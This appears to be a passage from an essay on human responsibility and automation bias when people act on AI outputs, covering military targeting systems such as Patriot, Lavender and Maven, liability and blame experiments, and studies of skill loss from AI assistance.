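American investigators found no negligence by the crew that shot down the Tornado, and nobody was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In the F/A-18 case, NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found soldiers had broken standard launch procedures. Hawley says an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer at the command centre, because he could have aborted the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging in hindsight. Central Command, which ran the war, decided against any discipline. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he didn't hold the soldiers responsible.

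This leniency seems fair to the Tornado crew, who did what the Army had taught them to do and had only a limited picture of the airspace. The officer in the F/A-18 case is harder to judge. He had the authority to stop the launch, but if Hawley is right, he didn't realise that his order would start it. He should have known which mode his batteries were in. The Army also should not have built its safeguard around a command that could launch a missile when the person giving it meant only to prepare the batteries.

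The people who set the classification criteria and shortened the training had months or years to think. The British inquiry listed the criteria and the training as contributing causes, but its published summary names nobody responsible for either. Everyone involved benefited from the problem of many hands, because each person's part in the deaths was small or excusable.

### Lavender

The Patriot crews had to hurry because a missile might have been about to hit them, whereas in Gaza the reported reason for hurrying was the number of targets.

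*Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazine *+972*, described an AI system that had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants whom the army could kill. Abraham's sources, Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously, said that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists without checking the raw intelligence. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure it was a man, and called himself a "rubber stamp". Nover writes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the system reportedly marked 37,000 people and had an error rate of about 10%.

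If these figures are right and the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could have approved all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. His check would have removed any women, but not men the system had wrongly marked. The check could therefore have caught only a small share of the errors, unless many of the people wrongly marked were women.

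The Israeli military disputes this account. It says analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law, as The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* reports. The military also describes its systems as tools for managing intelligence, and Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the military rejects "outright" the claim that they served a policy of killing tens of thousands of people. Nover points out that the military didn't deny that Lavender exists.

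The system's existence is fairly well established, but the 20-second figure, the error rate and the sweeping approval depend on anonymous sources. Those sources had direct knowledge, but readers can't tell how typical their experience was. The two sides may also contradict each other less than they seem to, because an army can require independent checks while its officers skip them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, identifies automation bias, fatigue and pressure to produce large numbers of targets as the likely causes of such shallow reviews.

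### Maven in Somalia and Iran

The American military's main targeting system began in 2017 as Project Maven, which used AI to search drone footage. Supporters hoped that this would make strikes more precise. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for this in Somalia, using records kept by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures:

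| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52, so the larger number of strikes doesn't explain the whole increase in deaths. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes there and could account for the rest. Because the military rarely discloses which strikes used AI, we can't tell from these figures whether Maven caused more deaths, but they are evidence against confident claims that it saved lives.

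By 2026, Maven did much more than search video. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, describes how it combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications on one screen, suggests targets and weapons, and lets a commander choose a strike by clicking. In the first 38 days of the war that began on 28 February, American forces hit more than 13,000 targets, an average of about one every four minutes. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and analysts had selected some of the targets years before.

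On the first day of that war, American missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab during lessons. The local prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, while other reports put the toll at more than 170. Officers had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence, according to the preliminary findings of a US military investigation described by The New York Times (2026). The school building had once belonged to the military base next door.

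What part AI played is much less certain, and the reports point in different directions:

- In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was probably not the cause. The sources in Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, also blamed human analysts, who had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school. He argues that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake.
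- In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's own targeting platform had carried warnings to check old intelligence again, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays this account.
- In October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, old images and an overreliance on AI, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Advisers to the defence secretary had told staff that the report would stay unpublished until at least 3 November.

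These accounts could all be partly true. A commander who sees a target neatly displayed and ranked on a screen may not think to ask how old the underlying record is. In that case, the original mistake was human and the software made it easier to overlook.

CNN's account is the most troubling for the people in charge. If it is right, they ignored a machine's warning that their information might be years out of date, rather than following the machine too readily. That would make it much harder for them to plead ignorance than for the Patriot crews, who had no reason to doubt what they saw.

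### Experiments and lost skill

These cases don't show how common automation bias is among soldiers, because investigators and journalists study disasters rather than routine decisions that went well. Experiments can help, and the best known is a survey experiment that Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published in 2024, with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then saw advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

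In one experiment, people who knew the least about AI were slightly reluctant to follow it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introduction to AI might make soldiers trust it more without improving their judgment. But the participants were members of the public, their mistakes had no consequences, and the experiment predates the systems that armies use now.

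Studies of serving personnel are more relevant, though some measure attitudes rather than performance. Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer, has surveyed officers at American war colleges about how far they would trust AI-enhanced weapons. An officer who says she would be cautious may still approve a real list quickly at the end of a long shift. Hawley has more direct evidence from tests of new Patriot software with trained crews. He reported that, as of 2017, mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when a test departed from its script. This is discouraging because the Army was by then teaching crews to question the system's classifications, although he gives no error rates.

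Evidence that automation erodes soldiers' skills is weaker still. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports an official judgement, given in an Army briefing after the 2003 war, that some of the skills Patriot officers needed to keep track of the airspace "have atrophied". The briefing attributed this to 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles. The officers may therefore have lost the skill because the Army stopped teaching it, and would perhaps have lost it with a less automated system too. Hawley also warns that operators can lose basic proficiency when a machine does the work, but his best example is airline pilots. To measure the loss in soldiers, researchers would have to test the same people without the machine before they started using it and again some years later, as the colonoscopy studies did with doctors.

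The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned about a different kind of skill. In work published in 2013 and 2015, she argued that automation could cause "moral deskilling" in the armed forces. Her argument runs roughly like this:

1. People learn to make good moral judgements by making them repeatedly in real situations, much as they learn other practical skills.
2. If machines take over decisions about the use of force, soldiers will get less of this practice.
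3. So soldiers may lose the ability to judge when force is wrong, or never develop it, even though someone still needs that ability to supervise the machines.

Vallor's argument starts from Aristotle's plausible idea that people develop moral skill through practice. An officer who checks only whether a target is male gets hardly any practice in deciding whether an attack is justified. But practice can also teach bad habits, and soldiers who kill often may become less sensitive to what they are doing. Armies can teach moral judgement in other ways, such as exercises and discussion of past cases. Vallor allows that technology could improve people's moral skills if designers aimed for that. Her argument gives armies a reason to look for moral deskilling, but it isn't evidence that any army has suffered from it.

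### What the law requires

Soldiers are responsible for crimes they commit themselves, and the law of war can also hold their commanders responsible. Under the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, command responsibility requires roughly that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime,
- she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing it or about to, and
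- she failed to take all necessary and reasonable steps to prevent it or to have it punished.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the court, but versions of this rule are also part of customary law, which binds every state.

The first requirement is hard to meet when a machine makes the mistake. Software can't commit a crime. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds, honestly believing that the man is a fighter, may not have committed one either, because war crimes usually require intent or something close to it. If nobody below the commander has committed a crime, she can't be guilty of failing to prevent one.

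She may still be guilty because of her own decisions. If she knows that one name in ten is wrong and still orders her officers to spend 20 seconds on each, she has chosen a procedure that she knows will kill civilians by mistake, which goes beyond poor supervision. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, which would help a prosecutor here, but lawyers usually read the Rome Statute as requiring more.

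The law of war also requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. An army can breach this duty even if no individual has committed a crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the United States breached it at Minab by relying on outdated intelligence. In September, Crust News reports, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and said that the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Negligence alone is generally not a war crime. The State Department said it did not consider the mission's report credible.

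The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It leaves that level undefined so that it can vary with the weapon and the situation. Hawley's experience suggests that such wording can achieve little. Patriot was subject to an older requirement of "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined, and he says officials considered it met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

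The directive also covers only weapons, while Maven and Lavender produce recommendations for people who then use ordinary weapons. It requires a special review for a missile that picks its own target, but may not require one for a program that picks 1,000 targets for human approval. In 2026, the House Armed Services Committee proposed closing this gap in its version of the annual defence bill by making the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes an analyst who said this would be a "big change". Oliverio's (2026) *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* reports that witnesses at a hearing in Congress that September warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control.

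Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014, mainly under a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons. No treaty specifically regulates them yet. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Their Review Conference in late 2026 gave them an opportunity to start negotiating a treaty. Article 36, a British campaign group, urged them to take it and to give separate attention to AI systems that recommend targets. A treaty limited to weapons that fire without human approval would not cover a system like Lavender if someone clicked to approve each name.

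### Extended, advised or replaced?

Hernández-Orallo and Vold's notation gives three ways to describe an officer who approves a machine's recommendation. The machine may extend him (A[E]), work with him as an adviser (A + E) or replace him (A ← E). The answer can differ for different parts of the same decision:

| Person | What the machine settled | What he could still decide | Best description |
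|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot crew member facing the Tornado | That the object was a missile | Whether to fire or wait | Advised, but with little chance to check the advice |
| Officer in the F/A-18 case, on Hawley's account | That the object was a missile, and when to fire | Whether to abort after launch | Replaced at the moment of firing |
| Officer who gives each name 20 seconds | That the man is a militant | Whether to approve the attack or ask for more evidence | Replaced on who is a militant |
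| Officer who compares each name with other intelligence | Which names he sees first | Whether the evidence supports an attack | Advised |

The officer who gives each name 20 seconds comes closest to meeting the trust-and-glue conditions, because he accepts the list almost automatically. But he wasn't coupled to the machine while it classified people, because it had finished before he saw the name. Even if its classification counts as his own belief, the only reason he can give for it is that the machine produced it, which is no defence when a man's life depends on the classification.

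A better way to tell whether the machine is advising the soldier or replacing him is to ask what he would do if it were wrong about this particular man. He would still approve the attack unless checking the target's sex revealed the mistake. His approval therefore adds almost nothing to the decision about who is a militant, and the system fails the tracking condition for meaningful human control.

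A soldier whose judgment has been replaced by the machine's isn't completely excused, because he knows he is approving a killing without having looked at the evidence. If he could have opened the file or refused, he deserves blame for not doing so. If his commanders set the pace and punished anyone who slowed down, most of the blame belongs to them. A Patriot crew member has a better excuse, since he had one minute, believed he was under attack and had no file to open.

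Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would prevent a responsibility gap until combat became too fast for humans to give it. The accounts of Lavender suggest that this safeguard can fail much sooner, even when no enemy is forcing officers to decide quickly. An army that wants to know whether its officers are still making the decisions could give them a practice list that includes people it knows to be harmless, and count how many of those people they approve as targets.

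## Whom do people blame when a joint decision goes wrong?

The US military punished nobody for the Patriot shootdowns, but the people closest to the controls often fare worse. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. An operator becomes a moral crumple zone when she takes the blame despite having little control, which protects the technology by making it seem faultless.

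### Air France 447

One of Elish's main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. It happened in four steps:

1. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed. The autopilot can't fly without them, so it handed control to two fairly junior pilots, who had mostly flown highly automated planes. The computer's usual protection against stalling (losing lift) also switched off.
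2. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the plane stalled. The correct response to a stall is to push the nose down.
3. The other pilot tried to take over, but neither could feel through his own controls what his colleague was doing.
4. The nose rose so far that the computer rejected the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the warning started again, so the right move seemed to be causing the problem.

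The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze. French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback they got from the plane, but American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this plane. Elish adds that regulators count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can officially have failed.

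The pilots did make a serious mistake, since recovering from a stall is a basic skill. So a person can be at fault and still be a moral crumple zone, if they are blamed out of proportion to the control they had. This makes the idea hard to test, because people can disagree about how much control someone had.

Elish gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, not the technicians. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the story became public only after months of inquiries had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish concludes that moral crumple zones are most likely to form straight after a well-publicised accident. If so, blame should spread to others as investigators learn more.

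### The Uber crash in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The official NTSB report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before hitting her but never recognised her as a pedestrian. Uber had disabled automatic emergency braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Fortune, 2019) and relied on the driver to step in. Vasquez looked up about one second before the impact.

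The police said she had been streaming a television show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on another phone and she was looking at a messaging program that Uber employees used for work, according to Newsday (2023). Within days of the crash, the local police chief had said that Uber was probably not at fault.

| | What investigators found | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Her failure to watch the road was the probable cause. | Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years' supervised probation. |
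| Uber | Poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and no adequate measures against complacency contributed. | It faced no criminal charges. It settled with Herzberg's family and stopped testing in Arizona, where the governor had banned its tests. |
| State of Arizona | Its transport department's oversight of testing was insufficient. | Investigators recommended that it require companies to apply before testing, and have experts assess the applications. |

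Investigators also listed Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs as a contributing factor. The investigation spread the blame, as Elish's account would predict, but only Vasquez was criminally punished. Local prosecutors had worked with Uber on a safety campaign, so they passed the case to another county. Its attorney, Polk (2019), found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, and Jones Day (2019) notes that her office didn't explain why.

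Vasquez only partly fits the idea of a moral crumple zone. She could have watched the road, and the prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". But people do that job badly, as Bainbridge warned in 1983, and Uber had her do it without a second employee in the car. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* adds that the car didn't alert her, and asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. She deserved some blame, but it is hard to see why a company that had removed a safeguard and barely supervised its drivers deserved none under criminal law.

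### Sharing blame with a machine

Experiments can show how much the presence of AI affects blame because researchers can change one detail of a story and leave the rest alone, which they can't do with a real accident.

In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023) asked 746 people to read about a driver at a junction in poor visibility, with another car approaching. An AI assistant was either switched off or giving warnings, and the driver either crashed or didn't. Participants rated how responsible the driver and the assistant were on a scale from −100 to 100.

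When the driver crashed, having the assistant on lowered her responsibility rating by 28 points and raised the assistant's by 47, though the assistant's remained well below hers. When she avoided the crash, having the assistant on lowered her rating by 43 points and raised the assistant's by 137, so participants rated the two about equally responsible. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or just vibrated the steering wheel. Participants still described the assistant as a tool.

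Another 194 people read the crash story with a warning system that didn't use AI, and they gave the device no extra responsibility when it was on. Longin and colleagues conclude that people share responsibility with a device only if it involves AI. The evidence supports this well for the device but less well for the driver. Her responsibility rating still fell by 17 points when the ordinary device was on (confidence interval about 6 to 29 points), although the main statistical model found no significant effect.

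The driver also lost more credit for a success than blame for a failure. People at work seem to expect a similar loss of credit. Ye cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists hid their use of AI in case colleagues thought them lazy.

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to find the opposite. In four experiments, 1,801 people read about a two-member bank team that had mishandled loan applications. The team was either two employees or an employee and an AI system, and the story didn't indicate which member had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider, where 100 meant it all belonged to the employee they were judging. In some versions, they imagined being that employee.

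| Employee and mistake | Share when paired with AI | Share when paired with a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Oneself, discrimination | 48 | 41 |
| Someone else, falsified financial records | 65 | 51 |
| Someone else, wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 |
| Oneself, loans that customers couldn't afford | 59 | 48 |
| Someone else, discrimination | 64 | 55 |
| Oneself, discrimination (second test) | 56 | 45 |

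People held the employee more responsible when the partner was an AI than when it was a person, even when they were judging themselves. This is compatible with the driving study because that study compared a working assistant with one that was switched off, not with another person. Together, the results suggest that an AI takes some of the blame off its user, but less than a human colleague would.

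Nyilasy and colleagues think this is because people see AI as having little autonomy, or freedom to act independently. In the experiment with falsified records and wrong file numbers, differences in perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 points of a 12-point shift. In another experiment, participants rated whether their partner could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember and plan. They rated the AI much lower than a colleague on these abilities, but this didn't explain the shift. If they are right, blame depends more on how free people think an AI is to decide than on how much they think it understands.

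The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their verdict. No experiment measured both autonomy and mind, or changed how much freedom the AI had. All four experiments were about bank loans, and Nyilasy and colleagues didn't register their plans in advance.

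### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

In 2025, Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues studied whether AI affects the verdict on a radiologist who misses an abnormality. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 people read about a radiologist whose patient was suing her for missing a brain bleed, and another 682 read about a missed lung cancer. Both groups decided whether she had met her duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

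| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| It missed the abnormality too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| It missed it too, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| It found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| It found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the verdict was much harsher when the AI had found the abnormality. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Hindsight may also play a part. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes an older warning that jurors find it hard to excuse a radiologist for missing something they can now see for themselves, and an AI's alert also points out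 what the radiologist missed.

But some of the extra blame is reasonable. A radiologist who dismisses a warning has more reason to suspect a bleed than one who never received it, and what people know affects how responsible they are. The strength of that reason depends on how often the warnings are right, so it was sensible for participants to become more lenient when they learned that half the alerts were false. That information made a smaller difference in the lung cancer case.

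In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand without AI. Here the legal incentive favours better oversight, though Bernstein says in AJMC (2026) that reading twice takes longer.

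### The incentive to defer

In the brain bleed study, 73% of mock jurors sided against the radiologist who rejected the AI's correct alert, compared with 50% against the one who agreed with the AI's mistake. The patient suffered the same harm in both cases.

An earlier experiment on treatment decisions found the same preference. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited 2,000 American adults, about 1,350 of whom passed the checks for inclusion in the main analysis. Participants read about a doctor who got advice from an AI and then chose a chemotherapy dose that harmed the patient. They rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

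| Dose the doctor gave | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (900 mg) | 5.77 | 4.55 |
| Nonstandard (4,500 mg) | 5.09 | 3.87 |

Following the AI raised the rating by 1.22 points for either dose, compared with 0.68 points for giving the standard dose. A doctor who worries about being sued therefore has a reason to follow the AI even when it recommends five times the usual dose.

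In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Suppose a radiologist disagrees with 100 AI alerts and is right about 95 of them. If she rejects them all, she misses five abnormalities, and each could lead to a lawsuit in which the alert is evidence against her. If she accepts them all, 95 people have unnecessary tests, but they are much less likely to sue. Baird points out that these patients then suffer anxiety and discomfort, and everyone else pays more for healthcare.

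Deferring to the AI can be good for patients. A second scan is worth having if it prevents brain damage, and people often make a good system's results worse when they override it. But fear of blame discourages good overrides as well as bad ones. This fear would do the most harm where following the AI is dangerous, as with the large chemotherapy dose.

These studies show that the incentive exists, but not how strongly professionals respond to it. The radiologists in the German screening programme rejected about half of the alerts they saw, but they did not face American juries. The mock jurors also read a short account of a case, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case with one another. Most malpractice claims settle before trial, but lawyers base settlements partly on what they expect a jury to do, so jurors' attitudes can affect those cases too.

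### Part of the user, a colleague or a product?

The participants in the driving and banking experiments didn't consistently treat the AI's mistakes as the user's own, although we would expect them to if they saw the AI as part of the user. When they judged someone else at the bank, they gave the AI about a third of the responsibility. They gave a human partner nearly half, so they didn't treat the AI quite like a colleague either.

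The averages may hide disagreement among participants. In the story about falsified records, the answers varied about twice as much when the partner was an AI as when it was a person. Some participants may have seen the AI as a tool and put nearly all the blame on the employee, while others treated it as a full member of the team.

We can learn even less from the experiments about whether people see AI as a product, because participants could divide responsibility only between the two members of the team. Someone who thought the developer had sold the bank a faulty system could express this only by blaming the AI. The mock jurors likewise judged only the radiologist. *Radiologist burnout* reports that in a European Society of Radiology survey of the field, 41% expected radiologists to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.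 Sharing responsibility with the manufacturer treats the AI as a product, but radiologists have an obvious interest in giving that answer.

None of these experiments varied how closely the person and the AI were coupled, so they can't show whether people would blame someone more for a mistake made with a tool that had become part of her thinking. Researchers could test this by describing the same mistake by a doctor who has relied on her software every day for ten years and by one who first used it that morning, and letting participants assign blame to the doctor, the hospital, the developer or the AI. But participants might blame the experienced doctor more only because they think she should have known by then where the software goes wrong.

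## Can people work closely with AI and keep their own skill?

A doctor who has relied on her software every day for ten years may do much worse on a day when it is off. Whether this matters is less obvious than it seems. Nobody tests Otto without his notebook, and if he failed such a test, nobody would advise him to use the notebook less. This comparison raises the question of why anyone should test the doctor without her AI.

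### The case against unaided tests

The extended mind thesis gives the question some force:

1. If a tool is part of how a person thinks, the skill she has with it is her own skill.
2. A fair test of her skill includes everything she thinks with.
3. So a test without the tool measures only what is left after someone has taken part of her skill away.

On this view, testing the doctor with the software switched off would be like testing her with one eye covered. Hernández-Orallo and Vold ask whether students should sit exams with or without their AI extenders, and suggest that removing a closely integrated extender might even be unethical. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that anyone who disrupts a system someone is reasoning with needs a justification in proportion to what they cut off, even if the system only supports the person's thinking and is not part of it.

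So the challenge doesn't depend on the extended mind thesis. Someone who believes in embedded cognition also wouldn't test an accountant without a calculator, unless there was a reason to care how well she works without one.

One reason to keep a skill is that tools fail. If the software crashes halfway through a colonoscopy, the doctor can't leave the patient and wait for a technician. But a lawyer whose chatbot is down can usually finish her brief the next day. So this reason is strong only for work that can't wait, and even then a spare machine may cost less than years of practice.

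A better reason to keep one's skill is that someone has to check the tool's work while it is running. Otto doesn't need to remember the museum's address, but a lawyer needs to know the law to supervise her chatbot. Margondai and colleagues accordingly expect that tools people can trust automatically will affect skill differently from tools people have to check. The need to check is a good reason to keep one's skill in diagnosis, legal argument and programming, where spotting a subtle mistake takes much the same knowledge as doing the job. It is a poor reason in the case of citations, which anyone can look up. Colonoscopy is a mixed case, because a doctor can dismiss a false alarm just by looking at the spot, but she needs skill to find a growth that the software hasn't marked.

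Many people now use AI for work they could never have done alone. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 software developers at Microsoft, and 36.9% described work of this kind. People doing such work have no unaided skill to lose, but for the same reason they may be unable to check the result. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) studied people at a German university and found that they became less confident that they could prove an AI's answer correct as the problems got harder. This is weak evidence, because the study had only 21 to 36 participants at a time and no comparison group, but it fits what the developers reported. When users could not have done the work themselves, someone else has to check it.

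The tool may also belong to someone else. Otto owns his notebook, but a self-employed lawyer rents her chatbot by the month from a company that can raise the price, change the model or withdraw it. A hospital that runs a fixed version of its software on its own computers faces less of this risk. The lawyer's dependence on the company doesn't necessarily mean she should keep her skill. Hernández-Orallo and Vold conclude instead that nobody should remove part of a person's extended mind because she can no longer afford it. A legal right to keep the tool would protect her from the company, though not from outages or the tool's mistakes.

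Unaided skill therefore matters most in work that is urgent or that only an expert can check, and colonoscopy is both. It matters less for finding out whether a cited case exists, because that is not urgent and a non-expert can check the result.

### What counts as losing a skill

Hernández-Orallo and Vold recommend building extenders that people can remove "without disabling the user". Taken literally, this conflicts with their own definition, under which removing an extender removes its whole benefit. A more sensible reading is that removal should leave the user no less capable than if she had never used the tool.

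Measuring whether people keep their skill takes two comparisons. Trattner uses "tool-removal cost" for the immediate difference between working with the tool and working without it, and warns that this doesn't measure lost skill. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) defines a "skilling effect", which compares how well people decide without the tool after using it with how well they would have decided had they never used it.

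Suppose a radiologist finds 85% of tumours with her software and 75% without it, while similar radiologists who have never used it find 80%. Her rate falls by 10 points when the software is off. Five of those points are the software's benefit, measured against the radiologists who have never used it. The other five are the skilling effect, and only these are harm from the software. A hospital that compares its radiologists only with themselves, with the software on and off, can't tell the two apart.

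### Experiments that take the AI away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments in which some American adults had a chatbot, GPT-5, while they worked through a series of problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

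In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used before. Over half had been coding for at least seven years. Half the group had an AI assistant that could write the whole program. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library works.

| Test without AI | Average score of those who had used AI | Average score of those who had not | Gap in standard deviations |
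|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 0.45 |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 0.20 |
| Reading comprehension (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 0.42 |
| Programming quiz (52 people) | 50% | 67% | 0.74 |

The programming averages come from Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper itself reports a gap of 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is closer to 15 percentage points than to 17.

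The first fractions result is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying the chatbot's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, everyone took a short test before the chatbot appeared, and the gap between the groups was 6 points, down from 17 in the first.

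People who had used AI also gave up more often. They skipped 8% of the reading problems, while the others skipped 1%. In the second fractions experiment they skipped 10% and the others 7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped, the extra skipping would explain only about half of each gap. The rest could come from lack of practice or half-hearted attempts, and the experiments can't separate these.

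How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% who mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, and those who chose not to use it did best, solving 89%. The groups had similar scores beforehand, but on only three easy problems, which may not have shown differences in ability or determination.

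Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern by watching screen recordings. Four programmers who left all the coding to the AI finished in 19.5 minutes on average and scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked it only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The slowest group, four people who kept asking the AI to find and fix their errors, took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Two people who had the AI write the code and then asked it questions about that code scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people again chose their own approach.

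On average, the AI didn't save the programmers a significant amount of time. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because those without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Finding errors is the skill a programmer most needs to check what an AI writes. Shen and Tamkin left writing code out of the quiz, partly because they expect details such as syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. This makes it hard to dismiss their result as the loss of a skill that nobody needs any more.

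Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in high-school mathematics, which Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Is AI making us stupid?* Some students practised with a chatbot that would solve the problems for them, some with an AI tutor that probed their understanding without giving answers, and the rest without AI. The chatbot group did better in practice than the group without AI, but worse in a later test that everyone took unaided. The tutor group did no worse in the test than the group without AI.

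In a newer experiment, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, asked 124 people to put six objects in order from a set of clues. For 20 minutes, two of the three groups could pay to have a simulated AI reveal the position of an object, at either a low or a high price in points. Everyone then worked alone. All three groups got faster at placing objects correctly:

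- The group without AI improved by 1.95 objects per minute.
- The group with expensive help improved by 1.66.
- The group with cheap help improved by 1.32.

The order is what we would expect if help replaces practice, but the difference between the first and last groups is weak evidence because it passed only a lenient statistical test. Wu and colleagues also found that people who had asked for help did worse afterwards than those who hadn't. That comparison isn't randomised, since people chose whether to buy help. Of the 82 who could have bought it, 33 never did, and they may already have been better at puzzles.

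### Learning less and losing a skill

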